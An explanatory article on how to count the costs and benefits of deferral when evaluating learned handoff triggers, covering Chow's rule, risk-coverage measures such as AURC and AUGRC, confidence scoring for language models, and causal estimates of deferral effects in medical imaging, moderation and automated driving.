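# Counting the costs of deferral when evaluating learned handoff triggers

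## What is a handoff trigger, and what has to be counted when it fires?

A handoff trigger is a rule that decides, case by case or moment by moment, whether an automated system acts or hands over to something else. Engineers usually fit the rule to data, often as a threshold on the system's confidence. They build triggers into systems that are right most of the time, such as programs that read medical scans, filters that screen social-media posts, and cars that steer themselves on motorways. They hope that the machine can handle the easy cases, which make up most of the work, and a person can handle the rest, so that the two together do better than the machine alone. Testing this requires counting both the benefits and the drawbacks of the handoffs, which is easy to do incorrectly.

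### Model, trigger and fallback

In a system with a handoff trigger, a model produces a decision or an action, the trigger determines whether that output stands, and a fallback receives the cases the system hands over. The fallback may be a person, a team, a stronger model or a safe stop. Kept cases are those the system decides itself, deferred cases are those it hands over, and coverage is the share of all cases that it keeps.

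For example, Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues used a breast-cancer screening model that outputs a probability of malignancy and a measure of uncertainty for each mammogram (HealthDay, *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload*, 2025). If the prediction counts as confident, the model decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images. The team tried eight measures of uncertainty as candidates for the trigger. In a retrospective test on more than 40,000 exams, the strategy cut radiologists' workload by 38% and left recall and cancer detection unchanged (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025).

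A handoff trigger can be as simple as a score threshold, and moving the threshold can change how many cancers are found even when the model and the radiologists stay the same. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* examines 122,969 Norwegian exams that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Two radiologists reading every exam had found cancer in 0.61% of them. If the programme treated scores of 1 to 5 as negative and sent only 6 to 10 to the radiologists, reading volume would halve and detection would barely change, to 0.60%. If it sent only the 10s, detection would drop to 0.53%, or roughly 100 fewer cancers found. Catching some of the cancers that surfaced between screenings might raise the two rates to as much as 0.63% and 0.56%.

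In content moderation, the model might be a classifier that estimates the chance that a post breaks a platform's rules. The platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and queues the rest for human moderators. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes this two-threshold design in general form and notes that engineers can fit the thresholds to an existing classifier without retraining it.

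*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, when it has a fault or approaches something it cannot handle, such as the motorway exit, road works or missing lane markings. The warning must escalate within four seconds, and if the driver still does not respond, the car falls back on a manoeuvre that brings it to a standstill. Except after a severe failure, that manoeuvre may not begin until at least ten seconds after the demand.

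### Abstaining, deferring and taking over

Researchers often treat several kinds of handoff as one, though their consequences differ. Abstention means declining to answer, whether or not anyone else then answers. A plant-identification app that shows "no match" has abstained, and the user may not look any further. Deferral means passing the case to a fallback that then decides it, so every deferred case gets an answer, which may be wrong. Madras and colleagues base their argument on the observation that in most real settings someone eventually has to decide every case, including those the model passes on to others.

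*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost. This is convenient for proofs but can mislead an evaluator, because a constant cost can't reflect a fallback who does well on some cases and badly on others.

Taking over a running task is different again, because the situation changes during the wait. A mammogram stays the same until a radiologist opens it, but a car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres every second. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving while it waits for the driver. The driver must also be fit to respond before the request comes. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines this person as qualified and able to operate the vehicle and "receptive"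 to requests to intervene. The count has to include both the seconds the handover takes and the hours the driver spends ready beforehand.

### Chow's rule: a fixed price for not answering

The classic rule for abstention, from pattern recognition, is to abstain when the model's chance of error exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this best possible rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise.

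To see why, let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention c. Write p(x) for the true probability, given the input x, of the likeliest answer. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p(x), and abstaining costs c whatever happens. The cheaper choice is to

**abstain when 1 − p(x) > c.**

With c = 0.2, the model answers whenever it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The decision depends only on whether the probability reaches that threshold, so, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, learning whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 would not change the decision. With two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so abstaining is never better than answering when c is 0.5 or more.

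Real costs are rarely 0 and 1. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, sets out separate costs for correct predictions, wrong predictions and rejections. Chow's threshold then becomes how much more a rejection costs than a correct prediction, divided by how much more a wrong prediction costs than a correct one. If a missed fraud costs a bank $500, a referral costs $20 and a correct decision costs nothing, the bank should refer any transaction on which the model has more than a 4% chance of error.

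The rule is optimal when it uses true probabilities, but these are seldom available in practice, and the same survey warns against relying on the rule when the confidence scores are estimated from data. Suppose c is 0.1 and a model reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 80% of them right. The trigger hands off none of them, so each has an expected cost of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for abstaining.

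### When the fallback can be wrong too

Chow's formula contains nothing about who answers after the model declines. For deferral that has to change. Let e_M(x) be the model's expected error on the case, e_F(x) the fallback's expected error on the same case, and h the handover cost, meaning the time, labour, delay and added risk of the transfer itself, in the same units as the errors. Then the system should

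**hand over when e_M(x) > e_F(x) + h.**

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma. The model is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind, so a trigger based only on the model's uncertainty passes those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse, erring on 40% of such cases where the model errs on 30%, every handoff lowers the patient's chance of a correct diagnosis from 70% to 60%, even before counting the doctor's time. A trigger can also keep cases it should hand over. Suppose the model errs on 10% of some other group, the doctor errs on 2%, and each handoff counts as 0.03 of an error. The system should hand those cases over, but a Chow trigger with a threshold of 0.2 would keep them.

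Madras and colleagues prove that the two rules coincide in one situation, when the fallback's loss is the same on every case. The constant c in Chow's rule then equals that loss plus the handover cost. So anyone who uses a single confidence threshold to decide when to defer is in effect assuming that the fallback finds every case equally hard. That is a strong assumption about radiologists or moderators, and it is especially doubtful for the cases the model could not settle.

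Later theoretical work makes the same comparison with different inputs. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) considers several experts and no fee, so the optimal rule defers when the best expert is even slightly more likely to be right than the model. This is the rule above with h set to zero. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's consultation fee before comparing. For numerical predictions, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) state in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

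Montreuil and colleagues also show that e_F should refer to the final decision, not the fallback's raw answer. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Judged by its raw error, the model doesn't look worth its fee, but it may well be worth it once the system subtracts the steady bias.

### The full sum

The rule above governs one case. To judge a whole system over a month or a million miles, an evaluator needs a total:

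**total cost = cost of errors on kept cases + cost of errors on deferred cases + (number of handovers × cost of each) + standing cost of keeping a fallback ready.**

The training objective in Madras and colleagues has counterparts to the first three terms: the model's loss where it predicts, the decision-maker's loss where it passes, and an optional constant penalty per pass. It has no standing cost and doesn't need one for their purpose, because a cost that is the same whether or not the trigger fires cannot change the best decision on any single case, although it can easily change whether the system was worth installing.

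Driving shows the burden of standing by most plainly. Under the United Nations regulation, a driver who leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt sets off a transition demand. The car must also monitor the driver for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or touching the controls, and give a warning if fewer than two of these have confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the warning runs for 15 seconds, the car must demand a takeover. A driver can therefore spend a whole trip on call even if the system never needs help. FAME ties this duty to Level 3 automation, which relies on a person being ready to step in, and notes that Levels 4 and 5 do not. The burden of standing by disappears when nobody in the car has to do it, and regulators are moving in that direction. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*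 (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026.

Another difficulty with errors on deferred cases is that measuring them requires the fallback's decisions on those cases and a reliable judgment of whether each decision was correct. Theoretical studies generally assume that this information is given or can be gathered without a budget limit, as *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) observes about training data, but a hospital or a platform has to pay for it.

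### A worked example

Suppose a model working alone gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. With a trigger, it defers 200 cases to people and gets 96% of the other 800 right, which leaves 32 errors. People average 92% accuracy across all cases of this type. An evaluator who applies that average to the deferred cases expects 16 errors there and reports a total of 48, less than half of the model's original 100.

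Now suppose someone checks how people do on those 200 cases and finds that they get 75% right. They make 50 errors, which brings the true total to 82.

| | Errors on the 800 kept cases | Errors on the 200 deferred cases | Total errors | Cases people review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32 | 68 | 100 | 0 |
| Model with deferral, fallback assumed 92% right | 32 | 16 | 48 | 200 |
| Model with deferral, fallback measured | 32 | 50 | 82 | 200 |
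| People alone | 30 | 50 | 80 | 1,000 |

The model makes 100 errors in all, 32 of them among the other 800 cases, so on its own it would have made 68 errors on the 200 deferred cases. It would have been right on 66% of them, and people are right on 75%. This gap of nine percentage points is the effect of deferral on the deferred, which is the fallback's accuracy on those cases minus the accuracy the model would have had on them. The 200 handoffs remove 18 errors, or 0.09 of an error per handoff, so a handoff loses money if it costs more than 0.09 times as much as an error. The evaluator who assumed people would be right on 92% of the deferred cases would have put the saving at 0.26 of an error per handoff and approved handoffs at nearly three times the price they are worth.

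People alone would make 80 errors, two fewer than the combined system, but would do five times the labour. They do about as well as the model on the 800 easy cases and somewhat better on the 200 hard ones, though they struggle with those too. The combined system needs 800 fewer human reviews than an all-human service and makes 18 fewer errors than the model alone.

Suppose an error costs $100 and a human review, including the transfer, costs $5. The model alone costs $10,000. People alone cost $13,000, with $8,000 in errors and $5,000 in reviews. The system with deferral is cheaper than either at $9,200, with $8,200 in errors and $1,000 in handovers. But if keeping reviewers on shift through the quiet hours adds another $1,000, the total rises to $10,200, and it would be cheaper to let the model decide every case. Deferral breaks even with the model alone when this standing cost is $800.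 These figures are averages, and the 200 cases handed over may include some on which people do worse than the model, so a better trigger might still make deferral worthwhile with the same people.

Three mistakes could lead an evaluator to report misleading figures for this same system, such as a cost of $4,800 or an accuracy of 96%. The first is selection of cases. Accuracy is 96% on the 800 cases the system kept, but 91.8% over all 1,000. The second is an assumed fallback, which here credits people with 34 correct decisions they did not make. The third is a free handover, which leaves out the $1,000 of reviews and the $1,000 of waiting. In this example, whether the trigger is worth having depends on those two costs.

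## Why does accuracy on the kept cases overstate a system?

Accuracy on the kept cases rises whenever a trigger hands off cases that the model gets wrong more often than average, even if the model doesn't improve and nobody solves those cases. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and then left it unchanged. The classifier labelled 92.92% of 10,000 test images correctly. A threshold on its uncertainty kept 84.82% of the images, and the classifier got 97.95% of those right. The gain of five percentage points came entirely from leaving out the other 1,518 images, of which the classifier had mislabelled about 534 (35%). The 97.95% doesn't depend on how many of those 1,518 images a fallback would then label correctly.

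### The risk-coverage curve

Selective risk is the error rate on the kept cases alone:

**selective risk = errors among the kept cases ÷ number of kept cases.**

Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes as the entire trade-off between the two. At full coverage, selective risk is the model's ordinary error rate. Selective risk should fall as the threshold gets stricter, provided the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were random, the curve would be roughly flat.

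When a system keeps no cases, the formula divides zero by zero. Gogulapati reports the result as undefined, never as zero. *CHASE* (2026) sets it to zero, which gives a perfect score to a system that answers nothing. A system that rejects every case would also pass a test that requires a minimum accuracy on kept cases. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) acknowledges this, and so also looks for the system that properly accepts the most cases.

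### The area under the curve

To compare confidence scores without picking a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. They rank the test cases from most to least confident, then compute the error rate on the first case, on the first two, and so on up to the whole set. The AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives too much weight to a few confident errors. At low coverage there are very few kept cases to divide by, so a single error produces an enormous selective risk. They propose dividing by all the cases instead:

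**generalised risk = errors among the kept cases ÷ number of all cases.**

This equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. Its average over all levels of coverage is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC.

Suppose a model gets nine of ten cases right. If its one error is also its most confident answer, selective risk is 1 with one case kept, 1/2 with two, 1/3 with three and so on down to 1/10, and the average is 0.293. If the error ranks second, the first term becomes 0 and the others stay the same, so the average drops to 0.193. Generalised risk is 1/10 whenever the kept cases include the error. They include it at all ten levels of coverage in the first ranking and at nine in the second, so the averages are 0.100 and 0.090.

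| Confidence rank of the one error | AURC | Generalised area |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 10th (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first to second place changes AURC nine times as much as moving it from ninth to tenth. The generalised area changes by 0.01 for each place the error moves.

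Traub and colleagues also derive a formula for the generalised area. Let a be the model's accuracy, and let A be the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, a common measure of ranking known as AUROC. Then

**generalised area = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)².**

This is half the chance that, of two cases drawn at random, either both are errors or only one is and it has the higher confidence. The formula treats coverage as continuous, so it gives 0.095 and 0.085 for the example above, slightly below the ten-step averages.

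The paper sets five requirements for any measure that sums over thresholds:

- It should depend both on how often the model errs and on how well confidence ranks the errors.
- It should improve whenever one of those improves and the other stays fixed.
- It should express ranking quality in an interpretable way, as the distance from the ideal order.
- It should work with any confidence score.
- It should work with any error function, since plain accuracy misleads when some classes are rare.

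AURC does not meet the requirements of steady improvement and interpretable ranking. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Only four of the better method's 446 errors produced the peaks in its selective-risk curve up to about 27% coverage. Both methods' most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few labelling mistakes may be enough to decide such a comparison.

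The team then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by each measure. On five of the six, the top three depended on the measure used. The ranks were averaged over 500 resamplings of each test set, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The team objects to averaging selective risk across thresholds, but not to using it at a single chosen threshold, where it correctly gives a patient the error rate among accepted predictions.

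Generalised risk still leaves out the fallback's errors. In the 1,000-case example above, it would be 3.2%, because it counts only the model's 32 errors on the cases it keeps, while the whole system gets 8.2% of cases wrong. A trigger that hands over everything has a generalised risk of zero. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas and at least does not treat handoffs as successes, since it counts deferred images as neither diagnosed nor correctly classified.

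### Estimating the area from a finite test set

A test set gives only an estimate of a model's area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) over all possible cases. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is an error rate in which each error is weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases on which the model is no more confident than on that one. An error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. In a sample of 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case counts about eleven times as much as one in the middle. In the generalised area, it would count about twice as much.

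Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimates of AURC are biased in general but converge on the true value, with an error that shrinks as √(ln n / n) for n test cases. Going from 100 cases to 10,000 therefore cuts the expected error by a factor of about seven. They confirmed the trend on image and text data with batches of 8 to 1,024 cases. The weights are hardest to estimate for the most confident cases, which also affect the total most. A small difference in AURC between two systems on a few hundred cases is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

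Researchers can also get different areas from the same predictions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five folds and rescales the model's confidence separately in each. Pooling the folds mixes confidence values on different scales, so the pooled area can differ noticeably from the mean of the five separate areas.

### Scoring a language model's confidence

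Language models that state their confidence as a number tend to use only a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and to give its confidence. The model used only eight values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the sentences and left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next threshold rejected 39.7% and left 98.7% accuracy, and no rejection rate between the two was possible.

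Evaluators often draw straight lines between the points on an accuracy-rejection curve, even when no thresholds exist between them. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything, so the line rises from the last real threshold towards a perfect score, even though the system answers nothing at that point. Merdjanovska and colleagues recalculated the area under the curve with steps instead of lines. One popular method, which asks the model the same question four times and uses the level of agreement as its confidence, fell from 0.808 to 0.683 and from first to last among five methods. A method based on the probability of the answer's tokens, which produces many distinct values, stayed at 0.723.

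The Amazon researchers call the stepwise calculation a fair evaluation. It is fair in that no confidence score gets credit for thresholds it cannot offer, but it still measures accuracy only on the kept cases. The researchers also tried to get more distinct confidence values by weighting each digit of the stated confidence by the probability the model gave it. This produced 630 distinct values on the film reviews, and reaching 98% accuracy then meant rejecting 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%.

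Free-text answers add another problem, because an evaluation needs a way to decide which are correct. Many use an automatic measure of overlap with a reference answer. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that several of these measures favour short answers, as do several confidence scores. This shared bias makes those scores look better at spotting errors than they are. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive under the overlap measures but came last when another language model judged correctness. Model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 sampled answers, though Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source of the confidence score.

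Researchers can make a method look better by choosing a favorable measure of correctness. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, deliberately picked the measure that made each method look best. A score based on the least likely token in an answer then reached the top three in 50% of comparisons, against 12.5% under an average of several model judges. They recommend using that average, or tasks with exact checks, such as code and mathematics.

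### Thresholds tuned on the test data

A threshold is a fitted parameter, and choosing it on the test data makes the result look better than it will be in use. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which tests automatic checkers of mathematical proofs, reports choosing thresholds this way for its main results. A separate test set the thresholds on 100 other valid solutions to Putnam competition problems, aiming to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs. A checker that took 16 votes on each proof then rejected none of 58 invalid ones, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had drawn 16 votes for rejection, and the procedure therefore required an impossible 17 or more. The paper's own method rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones.

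A system can exceed its error target even when its threshold is set on separate calibration data, the standard remedy. *LEC* (2025) learns a threshold on calibration data for a chosen error rate α and then fixes it for the test. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this procedure exceeds its target. As the threshold loosens, each newly kept correct answer lowers a running total by α and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. The total fluctuates, so a search for the loosest threshold that passes can settle on one where the total is low by chance. If the expected total per case overshoots by β and the system keeps a share r of cases, the error rate can reach α + β/r. An overshoot of 0.005 adds at most half a percentage point when the system keeps every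 case, but up to five points when it keeps only a tenth of them.

Gogulapati uses a more cautious procedure, with separate images for training, fitting the scores, setting the threshold and final testing. The procedure fixes 315 candidate rules in advance and computes upper bounds on their error rates that hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence. With 1,000 calibration images, a rule certified to stay under 5% error had an observed error of 2.05%, so the cautious bound reduced coverage somewhat. With only 250 images, no threshold on two of the five confidence scores could be certified to meet the 5% target.

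There is evidence that a threshold can hand over close to the intended share of cases on new data. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), thresholds set on a random half of the test data came within 1.2 percentage points, on average, of the intended abstention rate on the other half. This doesn't show how many errors will remain among the kept cases. Two random halves of one dataset are also very similar, so the match may be less close on other data.

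### Systems compared at different coverage

A lower error rate on kept cases may only mean that a system kept fewer of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares two ways of filtering a model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions. At a confidence threshold of 0.85, the first filter released two answers and had an error rate of 0%, while the second released about 418 and had an error rate of 11.3%. On another set of 500 questions, the first filter released one answer, which was wrong, so its error rate was 100%.

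The obvious fix is to compare systems at the same coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this by reporting risk at 80% and 90% coverage alongside AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. The area alone can mislead a buyer who already knows the coverage they need. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that does best at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80%, so its area is favourable but its result is poor for a buyer who needs 80%.

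### Shift between test and use

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observed that researchers tested confidence scores almost exclusively on data resembling the training data. In use, many errors come from inputs that differ from it. In the later benchmark by Traub and colleagues, on a set of tissue images called CAMELYON-17-Wilds, the generalised area for the classifier's ordinary confidence was 0.008 on familiar test images and 0.091 on shifted ones, where 0.5 is the worst possible score. One method that practically tied for best on the familiar images came last of 13 on the shifted ones.

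### Unequal effects across groups

Average accuracy on kept cases can rise while accuracy for one group improves little or falls. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which models pick up misleading shortcuts. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

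On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. The model was confidently wrong about that group, so the trigger removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the mistakes.

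Jones and colleagues found that the disparities shrank when they trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention. Selective prediction then improved accuracy for every group, but this training needs group labels, which developers may not have. Later work applies similar checks to outcome classes. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* requires the kept cases to meet the accuracy target within each true class and each predicted class. *Not Just How Much, But Where* uses missed cases of critical classes among the kept cases as its main safety measure.

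### What the ranking measures are good for

Developers often have to choose a confidence score before anyone has decided who will take the deferred cases. They can't measure the fallback's performance yet, but they can measure how well each score separates the model's errors from its correct answers. Gogulapati tested whether a more elaborate score, based partly on how far an image lies from typical members of its class, would beat the model's plain confidence. The elaborate score did worse, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.923, and a developer can drop it on that evidence alone.

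The main defence of AURC came from Jaeger and colleagues, who argued that a pure ranking measure can reward a method that damages the classifier, because the damage may add errors that are easy to spot. AURC also accounts for the classifier's accuracy, in a single number that works for any confidence score. In their large comparison, a simple baseline, the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, did best overall, which cast doubt on years of more complicated proposals. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) also recommends AURC as a reliable overall measure, but notes problems as coverage approaches zero. Three of the four people who defended AURC in 2022 later co-wrote the criticism by Traub and colleagues, which replaces it with another ranking measure for the same purpose. Neither measure accounts for the fallback's chance of error on each case, which the deferral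 rule also requires.

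## What would have happened without the handoff?

The deferral rule compares the model's chance of error with the fallback's on the same case, but a working system normally records only one decision per case. If a radiologist reads a deferred mammogram, the hospital doesn't learn whether the model would have been right, and if the model clears a mammogram itself, the hospital doesn't learn what the radiologist would have found. A hospital can therefore know exactly how accurate its radiologists are on the deferred cases without knowing whether deferring them helped.

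Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. Every case has two: the result if the model decides and the result if the fallback decides. The effect of a handoff on that case is the difference between them. If a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the effect is +1 when only the fallback would be right, −1 when only the model would be, and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, people got 150 of the 200 deferred cases right and the model would have got 132 right. The 200 cases might break down like this:

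| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person is right | 102 | 48 |
| Person is wrong | 30 | 20 |

The handoffs corrected 48 errors and introduced 30, for a net gain of 18, or nine percentage points. An evaluator who has only the people's decisions sees 150 right and 50 wrong. Without the handoffs, the model might have got all 200 cases right or none of them, so as far as this evaluator can tell, the effect could be anywhere from −25 to +75 points.

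### When the model's answers are on record

The simplest remedy is to run the model on the deferred cases too and save its answers without acting on them. A platform that moderates posts can do this at almost no cost. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show what an evaluator can then calculate. Let T(1) be 1 if the person is right about a case and 0 if not, and let T(0) be the same for the model. Then

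**effect of deferral on the deferred = average of T(1) − T(0) over the deferred cases.**

Researchers usually report something else, the accuracy of the whole system minus the accuracy of the model alone. The two are closely related. On the kept cases, the system's answer is the model's answer, so those cases cancel out of the subtraction. What remains is the sum of T(1) − T(0) over the deferred cases, divided by the number of all cases. Therefore

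**gain in system accuracy = share of cases deferred × effect of deferral on the deferred.**

A gain of 0.02 means an effect of 0.40 per handoff if the system defers 5% of cases, and 0.04 if it defers 50%. Over 1,000 cases, both systems avoid 20 errors, the first with 50 handoffs and the second with 500. If a handoff costs a tenth as much as an error, the first system's handoffs save four times what they cost, while the second system's cost more than they save.

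The gain and the effect always have the same sign, so the usual figure is enough to tell whether deferral improves accuracy. It doesn't measure how much each handoff helps on average. An outside auditor can calculate that by dividing the gain by the deferral rate, without seeing the model's individual answers, provided both accuracies come from the same test cases.

### Seven systems on five datasets

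Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on one synthetic dataset and four real ones: everyday images, galaxies, offensive posts and chest X-rays. The simplest system defers the cases the model is least sure of, and the others also consider how well people do. The team trained each system on 70% of the data, set thresholds on 10% and used the remaining 20% to measure the effects of deferring.

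One system's results on the offensive posts illustrate the formula. The model alone was right on 87.8% of posts. Deferring every post to people raised accuracy to 90.8%, and so did deferring only 10% of them. The effect per handoff was about 0.03 when every post was deferred and 0.295 when 10% were. The two policies would look equal in a table of system accuracies, although one needs ten times as much human work.

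The model was better than the people overall at telling smooth galaxies from others in the galaxy images, with 84.3% accuracy against 74.3%. In the most accurate system, deferral lowered accuracy at most levels of coverage. At 80% and 90% coverage, system accuracy rose slightly, to 85.6% and 85.3%, which corresponds to effects of 0.068 and 0.096 per handoff. Neither effect was statistically significant after the team corrected for its 665 tests. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation here, but the evidence is too weak to establish that, because the data are compatible with either no benefit or a modest one. Both p-values were between 0.03 and 0.05, which would pass the usual 5% threshold for a single test, but the correction required a p-value below 0.000075. The estimates also rest on only about 400 and 200 deferred images.

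The chest X-ray task was to spot an airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. At 80% coverage, the effect was 0.209 over all deferred patients and 0.262 for men. For women it was positive but smaller, and not significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude from this that deferral benefits men and not women. That also goes too far, because the effect may be similar in both groups even if it is significant in only one. The test set had roughly 880 X-rays, so about 176 were deferred at this coverage. If half of those came from women, the effect for women would have been about 0.16. The result is a good reason to collect more data on women before using the system, since one group can gain little from handoffs even when the average effect is positive.

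### Labels and separate cases

All of these figures depend on the labels used to judge who was right. For the galaxies, the label was the majority view of 30 annotators, and the "person" was one of the 30, picked at random. If annotators split 16 to 14 on an image, a randomly chosen one agrees with the majority only 53% of the time, regardless of skill. Such ambiguous images are also natural candidates for deferral. The way the dataset defines a correct answer may therefore explain part of the people's poor results.

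An evaluation can just as easily be biased in favor of deferral. If a hospital treats the radiologist's reading as the truth, the radiologist is right on 100% of deferred cases by definition, and every disagreement counts as an error by the model. A fair comparison needs a label from another source, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

The method also assumes that handing over one case does not change the result on another. A shared workload violates this assumption, because a moderator with 500 posts in the queue may judge each one less carefully than a moderator with 50. An effect measured while the system defers 10% of cases may therefore shrink when it defers 50%.

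### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, perhaps because each run is expensive or because a vendor won't release them to an auditor. A hospital that uses a model to take over some of its doctors' cases has the reverse problem, since no doctor reads the cases the model keeps. Palomba and colleagues suggest regression discontinuity for both situations. This method, which economists often use to evaluate policies with a cut-off, compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it.

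Suppose a system gives each patient a deferral score K and hands over everyone with a score of at least t = 0.70. A patient at 0.701 and a patient at 0.699 are probably very similar, but a doctor decides the first case and the model decides the second. If T is 1 when the system's final decision is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

**effect at the threshold = limit of E[T | K = k] as k falls to t − limit of E[T | K = k] as k rises to t,**

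where E[T | K = k] is the average accuracy at score k. In practice, analysts fit a line to the results on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at t.

The gap equals the effect only under a continuity assumption, which requires that the accuracy the model would have and the accuracy the doctor would have each change smoothly with the score around t. If the hospital also orders a second scan for every deferred patient, the gap will include the benefit of the scan. Palomba and colleagues note that people may also try harder on a case when they know the system has deferred it.

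No test can confirm the assumption, but several can cast doubt on it. Analysts can look for gaps at false thresholds, where the decision-maker doesn't change, or in something deferral can't affect, such as the patient's age. They can also check whether scores bunch up on one side of t. The galaxy data did badly on the first and third checks. Most of the scores clustered around one value, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in accuracy.

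On the synthetic data, the effect at the threshold was −0.356 at 20% coverage and +0.485 at 60%, and it changed sign between 40% and 50%, close to where system accuracy peaked. On the real data, most estimates were not significant, because the estimates depend mostly on cases near the threshold and few test sets have many of them. One exception was the system for offensive posts described above, whose effect at the threshold was 0.348 at 90% coverage, similar to the average of 0.295 over all deferred posts.

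That similarity is not guaranteed, and a result at the threshold can't replace the average over all deferred cases. The result is more useful for deciding whether to move the threshold. If the effect there is positive, deferring slightly more cases would raise accuracy, and accuracy is highest where the effect is about zero. Palomba and colleagues leave handover costs out of this calculation. Under the deferral rule, a system with a handover cost of h should stop deferring sooner, at the point where the person's accuracy exceeds the model's by h.

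### Keeping some cases at random

We can also learn about the deferred cases by letting the model decide a few of them, chosen at random. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, work out the theory for models that abstain. In their example, a company offers a free image classifier that declines difficult images and a paid version that answers everything. A customer wants to know how good the paid version is before buying it. Choe et al. call this the counterfactual score, which is the average score the model would get if it could not abstain. In the 1,000-case example, it is 90%, while accuracy on the kept cases is 96%.

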